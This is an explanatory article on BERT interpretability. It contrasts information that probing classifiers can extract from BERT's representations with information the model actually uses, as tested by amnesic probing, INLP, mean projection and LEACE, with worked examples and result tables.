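# Which knowledge and input features BERT uses when it makes a prediction

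## BERT and the difference between storing information and using it

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It computes a list of numbers for every word in a text. It can use those numbers to predict a missing word or, after further training, to sort the text into categories. Researchers have recovered from these numbers parts of speech, much of the grammatical structure of a sentence, the kinds of things that names refer to, and some facts about the world. This doesn't show that BERT uses that information when it makes a prediction, since a network can store information that has no effect on its output.

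*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Google published the trained weights, which do not change, so a sound measurement from 2019 still describes the same model today. Applying that measurement to a newer model would require further evidence.

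### One sentence on its way through BERT-base

In the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the special token [MASK] stands in for a hidden word. Here "opens" is grammatical and "open" is not, because the subject is "boy".

BERT first cuts the text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two pieces, "flight" and "##less". Every word in the example stays whole. BERT also needs a [CLS] token at the front, which matters later for fine-tuning, and a [SEP] token at the end of each stretch of text. With these added, the example has ten tokens.

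Each token then receives a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors. One represents the word piece, one its position, and one whether it belongs to the first or second of two texts. The three occurrences of "the" therefore differ only in their position vector. Every [MASK] starts from the same word-piece vector. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for visualising the model, notes that this vector contains no information about the missing word. BERT therefore has to infer anything about the verb from the rest of the sentence.

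The ten vectors now pass through the 12 layers. Each layer has two parts, and the first consists of 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token *i*, a head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √64) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √64)

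The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j α_ij v_j. At the [MASK] position, a head could give "boy" most of the weight and copy part of the content of its vector there. The head can attend to tokens on both sides, which is why BERT is called "bidirectional", so "door" helps to fill the gap even though it comes later in the sentence.

The second part of the layer is a feed-forward block, which handles each token separately. It expands the token's vector to 3,072 numbers, transforms them, and shrinks the result back to 768. Both parts of the layer add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it. Information can therefore pass from layer to layer as long as nothing overwrites it, whether or not any later component responds to it.

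The vector that BERT holds for one token at one layer is a *representation*. The example has 120 of them, not counting the ten input vectors. An output layer uses the final representation at [MASK] to score each of the 30,000 word pieces, then converts the scores into probabilities. BERT may well rank "opened" highly, but "opened" fits one boy or several, so a test of grammatical number has to compare only the two forms that differ in number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, counted a prediction as correct when BERT gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. In the example, this means p(opens | context) > p(open | context).

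### Training, and the masked and unmasked settings

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In each sequence, they selected 15% of the token positions at random. They replaced the tokens at 80% of these positions with [MASK] and at 10% with random tokens, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. BERT had to predict the original token at every selected position, and training adjusted its parameters to make that token more probable. In a second task, next-sentence prediction, BERT received two stretches of text separated by [SEP] and used the representation of [CLS] to predict whether the second followed the first in the source text, which it did half the time. Neither task used labels for subjects, plurals or parts of speech, so anything BERT learned about grammar was a by-product of learning to make these predictions.

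Devlin and colleagues left 10% of the words selected for prediction unchanged because [MASK] never occurs in the texts that people later apply BERT to, and they wanted to reduce this mismatch. As a result, BERT can be used to predict a word either in the *masked setting*, where [MASK] hides the word, or in the *unmasked setting*, where the word is visible in the input. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) measured BERT-base's accuracy in both settings on the same English text. The model's first choice was the original word about 57% of the time in the masked setting and about 94% of the time in the unmasked one.

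Testing how BERT predicts visible words is useful because most probing studies, and nearly all practical applications, give it text with no words masked. Results from this setting are not interchangeable with results for masked words. When "opens" is visible, its word-piece vector already encodes its grammatical number. For a masked verb, Lasri and colleagues found no information about number at the input and a steady rise after that, until by the middle layers a simple classifier could recover nearly all of it. Elazar and colleagues found large differences between the two settings in several of their experiments and asked later researchers to distinguish between them.

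For most practical uses, BERT needs a further training stage called fine-tuning. A developer replaces the output layer with a new one for the task and trains the whole model on labelled examples, usually for two to four passes through the data. For text classification, the new layer works on the final representation of [CLS]. With three possible labels, it adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but training also changes the original 110 million. Each task therefore produces its own model, and a finding about BERT as Google released it may not hold for a fine-tuned copy. For example, Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning.

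### Encoded is not the same as used

A property is *encoded*, or extractable, if a separate classifier can predict it from BERT's representations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the representations while BERT stays frozen. A property is *used* if changing only that property inside the model would change the model's predictions. Testing this requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a representation, a component or the input to see how the prediction changes.

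In the example, BERT very probably encodes the number of both nouns, since Lasri and colleagues could read number off the representations of visible nouns at every layer with almost no uncertainty. But only the number of "boy" should determine the form of the verb. If BERT uses the subject's number, switching the representation of "boy" from singular to plural, while leaving the rest unchanged, should shift its preference from "opens" to "open". The same change to "keys", from plural to singular, should make no difference. If instead changing "keys" affected the verb and changing "boy" did not, BERT would be matching the verb to the nearest noun before it. A probe on the two nouns would give the same results in either case.

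An *input feature* is anything in the text, such as the presence of a word, the overlap between two sentences, or whether the last noun before the gap is singular or plural. A *shortcut* is an input feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being the reason the label is correct. Matching the verb to the nearest noun is an example. In "The boy [MASK] the door" the nearest noun is the subject, so a model that relied on this shortcut would do very well on a test made up of such sentences. Exposing the shortcut requires a sentence in which a noun that differs in number from the subject, such as "keys", comes between the subject and the verb.

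Both halves of the definition of "used" are harder to meet than they sound. An intervention on "keys" might slightly lower the probability of "opens" without changing BERT's choice of verb, so use is often a matter of degree. The "nothing else" condition is difficult because, as Elazar and colleagues caution, a model may not store properties separately, in which case removing one will damage others. They also treat the information their method removes as only an approximation of the intended property.

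Lasri and colleagues argue that a model cannot use a property that is not extractable, because later layers compute only from what earlier layers pass on and cannot restore lost information. Extractability is therefore necessary for use but not sufficient. In practice, however, a probe may be too weak to extract information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch between extractability and use in vision models that count objects. At the middle layers, swapping the object representations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. At the last layer, probes could read the count from these representations, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

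Other work suggests that models often store information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied newer language models in dialogues where the model had to infer how expert its partner was. The partner's expertise could be read from early layers, but changing this information affected the output only past the midpoint of the network. Neither result shows what BERT uses, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a successful probe has found something the model relies on.

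### Where the question was posed

Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020). They observed that most analyses tried to find out what BERT "knows", while "far fewer papers have focused on discovering what knowledge actually gets used".

Probes detect a good deal of syntax in BERT, but one study in the survey by Rogers and colleagues found that its predictions did not change when the experimenter shuffled the input words or removed subjects and objects. Rogers and colleagues wrote that either BERT's knowledge of syntax is incomplete or BERT does not need that knowledge for its tasks. They thought the second more likely, because extra training on grammatical parsing had made little difference to performance on other tasks. Probes also do well at distinguishing the names of people from those of places and organisations, but the survey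 reports that replacing the names in a test of coreference (deciding which expressions refer to the same person or thing) changed 85% of BERT's predictions. If BERT relied on a general notion of "person", fewer predictions should have changed.

The survey named three promising approaches. The first was amnesic probing, which removes a property from the representations and measures the loss on BERT's own task. The second was to identify the features that matter for predictions on a given task. The third was pruning, which removes components the model can do without, so the remaining ones must contain whatever the model needs. Pruning had already produced suggestive evidence. Some attention heads seem to encode the roles that people and things play in an event, but disabling them might not hurt performance on later tasks. Rogers and colleagues took this as a sign that the knowledge goes unused,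 though they warned that such conclusions are unreliable if BERT also stores the information elsewhere.

Six years later, the field accepts this distinction in principle but does not always apply it in practice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose rules for studying neural networks, one of which is to distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. They cite Elazar and colleagues' results on BERT in support.

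### Which knowledge, and which words

Asking what BERT uses can mean asking which knowledge inside the model it uses to make a prediction, such as grammatical number, part of speech or a stored fact. It can also mean asking how far input words such as "boy", "keys" or "door" pushed BERT towards predicting "opens". Researchers usually approach this second question with attribution scores, which measure how much each input token contributed to one prediction.

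Knowing which words mattered to a prediction does not show which knowledge about those words BERT used. If "boy" gets the highest score, that may be because it is singular, but "boy" is also a noun, stands near the start of the sentence, and refers to someone who might plausibly open a door. The score does not separate these properties. Replacing "boy" with "girl" and then with "boys" would help separate number from the rest, but that is a new experiment.

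Establishing that BERT uses a piece of information also does not identify the words it came from. Suppose an intervention at the [MASK] position showed that BERT uses number there. In "The boy with the key [MASK] the door", both nouns are singular, so the information could have come from either. Tracing it is difficult because, above the first layer, each token's representation combines information from several words. Lasri and colleagues found that most of the information about number reaches the verb indirectly, through other tokens. The vector for "with" might therefore carry the number of "boy", and disturbing it could change the predicted verb, although "with" has no number of its own.

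An intervention that changes BERT's prediction does not by itself show what the altered part was doing. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the part's supposed role and working out which quantities should change and which should stay the same. For example, if BERT uses the representation of "boy" to choose the verb's number, changing that representation to plural should shift BERT's preference from "opens" toward "open" but leave its preference between "opens" and "closes" roughly unchanged.

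## What probing classifiers can and cannot show

A probe tests whether a property is extractable from BERT's representations. To test for part of speech, a researcher takes sentences in which every word already has a label such as "noun" or "verb", runs them through BERT, and stores the representation *h* of each word at one layer. The probe must then predict a word's label from *h* alone. A linear probe does this with one matrix *A* and one vector *b*:

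p(label | h) = softmax(A h + b)

Each row of *A* contains the weights for one label. The label's score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in *h*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With 45 labels, a probe on BERT-base has 45 × 768 + 45 = 34,605 parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to minimise the average of −log p(correct label | h). The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences outside the training data. A nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers between *h* and the scores, so it can use combinations of numbers that no weighted sum captures.

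High accuracy on new sentences shows that a function of the probe's form can predict the label from BERT's representations of similar text. How much this reveals about BERT depends on what else could explain the accuracy. For example, many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that only identifies the word will label most words correctly.

### What probes find in BERT

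Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, trained nonlinear probes on multilingual BERT. Across 11 languages, the representations removed on average 88% of the uncertainty about a word's part of speech and 80% of the uncertainty about its dependency label (its grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object). Other researchers have recovered much of the shape of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, review this work and report that follow-up experiments struggled to separate syntax from meaning and from how close together two words are.

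*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) examines at which layers different kinds of information become available. The order is roughly the one in which older language software processed a text. Parts of speech come first, followed by syntactic structure, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference. This result describes where probes succeed, but it does not establish that BERT works out the meaning of a sentence from the syntax that probes find in earlier layers.

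### Probes can learn arbitrary labels

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of revealing what the representations contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. "Door" might become a verb and "boy" a preposition. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

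Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, an older network that also computes a word's representation from its context. Their figures therefore do not describe BERT, but the problem they found applies to any representation from which a probe can recognise words.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
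| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call this gap "selectivity", a term with a different meaning in research on interventions. The large nonlinear probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the representations.

The gap also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the part of speech. The same could happen in BERT, so accuracy alone does not establish which layer represents a property best.

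Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks, pointing out that the ideal solution to one is a lookup table and that preferring probes with a large gap penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least trustworthy probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the representations do, in a sense, contain the random labels, because each label depends only on the word, and the word can be recovered from the representation.

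Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two newer language models. A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to detect. In the second paper, a probe could exploit a representation's position in the model's reasoning, so the control labels depended on position instead of word identity.

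### Why BERT cannot add information to a sentence

Pimentel and colleagues made a more fundamental objection. If probing asks how much information a representation *R* contains about a property *T*, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no computation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else. BERT computes its representations from the sentence *S* and nothing else that varies, so

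I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representations. Someone could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from its representations, and applying the inequality to this reconstruction gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; BERT(S)). The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave different sentences different representations.

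On this view, a perfect probe measures how predictable parts of speech are in English and reveals nothing about BERT. Preferring simple probes also makes no sense. Any real probe gives only a lower limit on the mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

To see what BERT contributed in practice, Pimentel and colleagues compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so BERT's advantage was only 4.4% of the original uncertainty. On dependency labels, which depend more on context, the advantage rose to 12.2%, the largest in any of the 11 languages.

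For part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. That should be impossible, because BERT's representation of a word also determines which word it is, so it should contain at least as much information as fastText's. The probes had too little training data to find all of that information. Even these estimates therefore depended partly on how easy the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a separate question and urge researchers to define it more carefully.

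### Measuring how easy a property is to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses the length of a message to measure how easily labels can be extracted from representations. A hypothetical sender and receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender must transmit them in as few bits as possible.

One of their two methods divides the data into blocks. With *K* possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make the message short. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. If the first block has *t* labels, the total is

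L = t log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | representations in block i+1)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. The first block is just 0.1% of the data and the next ones are also small, so a property that a probe can learn from a few examples produces a short message. If the probe needs most of the data before it predicts well, the message is long, even if the final accuracy is the same.

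Voita and Titov tested message length on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's random labels. At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but the message was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

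A second approach limits what the decoder can compute. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages, which contain the sender's plans in full but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. They define information relative to a family *V* of permitted functions, for example all linear probes:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any function *f* in *V* can reach

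H_V(Y) = the same, when *f* receives no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

*V*-information is therefore the number of bits by which the input *X* improves the best permitted prediction of *Y*. If *V* contains every possible function, *V*-information equals ordinary mutual information, and the objection by Pimentel and colleagues applies again. If *V* is restricted, computation can increase *V*-information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a text, which makes more information usable without adding any. A layer of BERT can likewise make information about a grammatical property more usable without adding any.

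This also explains why a failed linear probe does not prove that a property is absent. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a representation can contain much information about a property in a form that a restricted decoder cannot use. Suppose two of the 768 numbers are each either +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a noun is plural exactly when the two numbers match. Together they determine whether the noun is plural, which is one bit of information. Yet no weighted sum of them improves a linear probe's predictions, so the *V*-information for linear probes is zero. A probe with a small hidden layer could learn the rule, and BERT's feed-forward blocks have hidden layers, so a later part of BERT could use what the linear probe missed.

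When a linear probe fails, researchers can repeat the test with a nonlinear probe to check whether the information is encoded nonlinearly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this on networks trained on artificial tasks and found that the nonlinear probe recovered nothing more where the linear probe had done poorly. This makes it more likely that the information is absent, but a more powerful decoder might still recover it.

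### Properties that the training task did not need

Even a perfect measure of how easily a property can be extracted from a model's representations would not show whether the model uses that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on data in which a property could not help with the task.

The task was natural language inference, in which the model receives two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept only the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help the model predict the answer. They built a second dataset with only singular subjects and a third with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same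 models on equally large samples of the original data, in which tense and number varied.

The study tested a simple sum of word vectors and three versions of a recurrent network, but not BERT. All four models started from pretrained word vectors. After training, a probe with one hidden layer predicted the tense of a sentence, or the grammatical number of its subject or object, from the model's sentence vector. The test used different target words from the training data, so memorising words could not explain a good result.

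For one of the recurrent networks, the probe's accuracy on tense was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after the network was trained only on past-tense sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Across all four models and all three properties, removing variation in the property from the training data never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

Much of the information about tense had come from the pretrained word vectors. Training the same network on the full dataset from random word vectors instead lowered accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and with random word vectors it again made little difference whether tense had varied in training.

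A final experiment used strings of letters, and the correct answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. This did not affect the correct answer, but a probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, and using a larger probe did not necessarily recover more of it.

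The result applies most directly to fine-tuned BERT, which also starts from pretrained weights. If a probe finds tense in a copy of BERT fine-tuned for natural language inference, the information may be left over from pretraining. The result applies less directly to BERT's original task, because predicting missing words often does require tense and number.

Newer models also retain information that their answers do not need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that process images and text whether a certain object was in a picture. Linear probes recovered the colours and number of the other objects almost perfectly, although the answer was only "yes" or "no". They note that a general-purpose model may have to keep such details for later questions.

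BERT can use a property only if some decoder could extract it from BERT's representations. A probe that reads a single token's representation can still miss a property that BERT uses, because BERT's later layers receive the representations of all tokens. A probe can also extract a property that BERT doesn't use, and Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and use in their experiments on BERT.

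### Predicting representations from properties

Probe accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare with each other, since the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of labels. Shen and colleagues address this by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts BERT's representation of a token from a list of its known properties. The syntactic properties include part of speech, dependency label and depth in the syntax tree, while a fastText vector stands for the word itself. The probe is a linear regression, and its error is the share of the variation in the representations that it fails to explain:

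unexplained variance = 1 − R²

The researchers then remove one group of properties, refit the regression, and measure how much the error rises. If syntax only appeared to be encoded because it correlates with word identity, removing the syntactic properties would not raise the error as long as the fastText vector remained.

In BERT-base, the error rose when Shen and colleagues removed either the word vectors or the syntactic features, and it rose more for the word vectors. BERT's representations therefore contain syntactic information that word identity does not account for. This supports earlier probing studies against the objection that their probes had found only word identity. Shen and colleagues caution, though, that the ranking of the two groups depends partly on how many numbers describe each one.

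The two kinds of probe can also give different results. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers. But in the encoding probe, these sounds explained almost none of the variation in those layers, because speaker identity explained nearly all of it.

An encoding probe still measures only a statistical association, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A property could decide BERT's predictions or have no effect on them, however much or little of the variation in BERT's representations it explains.

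## Removing a property from BERT and measuring the damage

If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information should make its predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues test this with amnesic probing, which measures how many more words BERT gets wrong after the deletion. Almost any change to a representation lowers accuracy somewhat, so a drop is evidence that BERT uses the property only if losing that property caused it. The original study reported some very large drops. A 2025 re-run with more precise removal methods found much smaller drops, which are easier to attribute to the property.

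### Deleting a property direction by direction

Elazar and colleagues used a removal method called INLP (iterative nullspace projection), which starts with an ordinary linear probe. When a property has two values, such as singular and plural, the probe needs only one weight vector. It chooses between the values according to how far a representation extends in the direction of that vector. INLP deletes this part of the representation. If *w* is the weight vector scaled to length one, the projection is

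h′ = h − (w · h) w

Take a representation of just two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction w = (0.8, 0.6). The dot product w · h is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32) from *h* leaves

h′ = (0.24, −0.32)

This vector has no component along *w*, since 0.8 × 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.32 = 0. The same is true of every other projected representation, so this probe can no longer distinguish between them. If a property has more than two labels, INLP removes the weight vectors for all the labels at once.

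INLP then trains a new probe on what remains. Information about a property is usually spread over many directions, so the new probe can often still predict the property, and INLP removes its directions too. The process stops when a new probe's accuracy is within one percentage point of that achieved by always guessing the most common label. For the 41 dependency labels, this took 18 rounds and removed 738 directions (18 × 41).

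BERT's weights stay the same. In the main experiments, Elazar and colleagues removed the property from the final layer and passed the result to the output layer, which predicted the word. These experiments therefore test whether the output layer uses the property, and they can miss a property that matters only earlier in the network. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of all the word pieces shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

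One control for interpreting a drop in accuracy, the random-direction control, removes as many directions as INLP did but picks them at random. If this lowers accuracy as much as INLP does, the drop may only reflect the size of the change, and the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property.

In the gold-label control, Elazar and colleagues restored the removed property by attaching 32 extra numbers to each projected representation, with a different set for each label, and retraining the output layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, INLP must have removed something else as well.

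### The original results

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-base on six properties. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94% unmasked and 57% masked.

| Property removed | Unmasked: INLP | Unmasked: random directions | Unmasked: gold labels returned | Masked: INLP | Masked: random directions | Masked: gold labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
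| Dependency labels (41) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine parts of speech (45) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse parts of speech (12) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Types of name (19) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

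Coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, provide the clearest evidence that BERT uses a property. In the unmasked setting, removing them with INLP lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while random removal lowered it only to 89.65%. The KL divergence was 3.21 for INLP and 0.36 for the random control. Removing name types, such as person and place, had a smaller effect that also exceeded the control in both settings.

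The drop for dependency labels was the largest but is the hardest to interpret. INLP removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. In the masked setting, INLP removed 820 directions, which is possible only because its directions overlap. Both kinds of removal then left an accuracy of 4.67%. Since neither left anything useful, comparing them can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

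Removing information about phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy in the unmasked setting, where it rose slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

BERT's original accuracy is too low a baseline for the gold-label results, because gold labels help even when nothing has been removed. When Elazar and colleagues added the labels to intact representations and retrained the output layer, accuracy in the unmasked setting rose by 3 to 4 points, to about 97% or 98%. After removal, adding the labels restored accuracy to that level for coarse parts of speech but not for fine ones, and accuracy with dependency labels fell far short. In the masked setting, the true part of speech of a hidden word is also a strong hint, so an accuracy of 66.49%, above BERT's original 56.98%, does not prove that INLP removed only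 part of speech.

Probe accuracy did not predict these losses. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, when guessing would give 59.25%, yet removing this information caused no loss. Removing dependency labels caused the largest loss, although they had the lowest probe accuracy of the six properties (76.00%). The rank correlation between probe accuracy and loss was close to zero (p = 0.87), though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

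### Function words suffer most

Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy much more on determiners and conjunctions than on nouns. In the masked setting, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, and on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28%. Accuracy on nouns fell from 42.91% to 34.26%, and random removal alone lowered it to 38.94%.

English has few determiners and conjunctions but many thousands of nouns, so knowing that a gap needs a determiner helps much more in predicting the word than knowing that it needs a noun. BERT's errors fit this explanation. After the removal, it predicted "rotate" where the text had "and", and "final" where it had "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

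Elazar and colleagues also removed single distinctions, such as the one between determiners and all other words. Removing the determiner distinction lowered overall masked accuracy by 5.94 points, compared with 1.19 for nouns and 1.38 for verbs. The random controls lowered it by at most 0.92 points.

### Removing a property from earlier layers

A property can also be important before the final layer. To test this, Elazar and colleagues removed it from one intermediate layer and let the remaining layers run as usual.

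When words were visible, removing coarse part-of-speech information had by far its largest effect at layer 11, where accuracy fell 41 points more than in the random control. Yet probes could identify coarse parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. The layer order that probes suggest, with parts of speech first, is therefore a poor guide to where this information affects predictions. When words were masked, the effect was largest around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could identify parts of speech accurately only in the last layers. Removing phrase-boundary information had some effect in the middle layers when words were masked, which fits the suggestion that BERT uses it before the final layers.

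Later layers can partly restore what INLP removes, because INLP deletes only the information that a linear probe can find. Elazar and colleagues checked this by training new probes on the layers after the removal. When they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers in the unmasked setting, the probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After removal from a later layer, they scored 17 to 46 points below. Removing a property from an early layer may therefore have little effect on word prediction even if BERT uses that property, because later layers can recover it.

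### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes hundreds of directions because each probe captures only part of the information. Two newer methods avoid removing so many by using averages instead of trained probes.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear probe can detect a property if the average representation is the same for every label. When the labels are parts of speech, for example, a linear probe's average score for all nouns equals its score for the average noun. With the usual loss functions, its average loss on the nouns therefore cannot be lower than its loss on that average. If the average noun, verb and determiner are identical, the probe can do no better than ignore the representation and guess from how common each label is. The condition is also necessary, because any difference between the averages would let some linear probe do better than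 that guess.

Mean projection removes these differences in a single step. For each label *k*, it computes the direction

d_k = average of words with label k − average of all other words

and projects out all of these directions together. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, so mean projection removes at most 12 directions. INLP needed 264 in the original unmasked experiment.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal but changes the representations as little as possible. Its formula is

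h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all representations, and *W* is a whitening matrix that rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part in directions correlated with the labels, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation.

Suppose in the two-number example μ is zero, the numbers are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, and the averages for singular and plural differ along (0.8, 0.6). Whitening divides each number by its standard deviation, which turns *h* = (2, 1) into (1, 1) and the direction into (0.4, 0.6). The part of (1, 1) along this new direction is about (0.77, 1.15). Reversing the whitening gives (1.54, 1.15), and subtracting this from *h* leaves (0.46, −0.15). LEACE therefore moves *h* by 1.92 units, compared with 2.2 for the plain projection.

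Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) can equalise the averages with a smaller average squared change. The edit is not guaranteed to remove nonlinear information, so later layers of BERT may still recover some of the property.

A less precise method can exaggerate how much a model depends on a property. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from every layer of several newer language models that predict the next word. In LLaMA 7B, removal with LEACE raised prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method, which does not adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. Random removal left the loss at 0.69.

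### The 2025 re-run

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the final-layer experiments for dependency labels and both kinds of part-of-speech label. They compared all three removal methods, each with its own random control. BERT's accuracy before removal was again 94.12% unmasked and 56.98% masked. The table shows its accuracy after removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

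| Setting and property | INLP (random) | Mean projection (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, dependency labels | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| Unmasked, fine parts of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Unmasked, coarse parts of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |
| Masked, dependency labels | 16.96 (9.24) | 44.61 (56.70) | 48.20 (56.54) |
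| Masked, fine parts of speech | 13.94 (4.67) | 34.20 (56.69) | 37.60 (56.58) |
| Masked, coarse parts of speech | 33.29 (54.29) | 48.56 (56.87) | 50.44 (56.74) |

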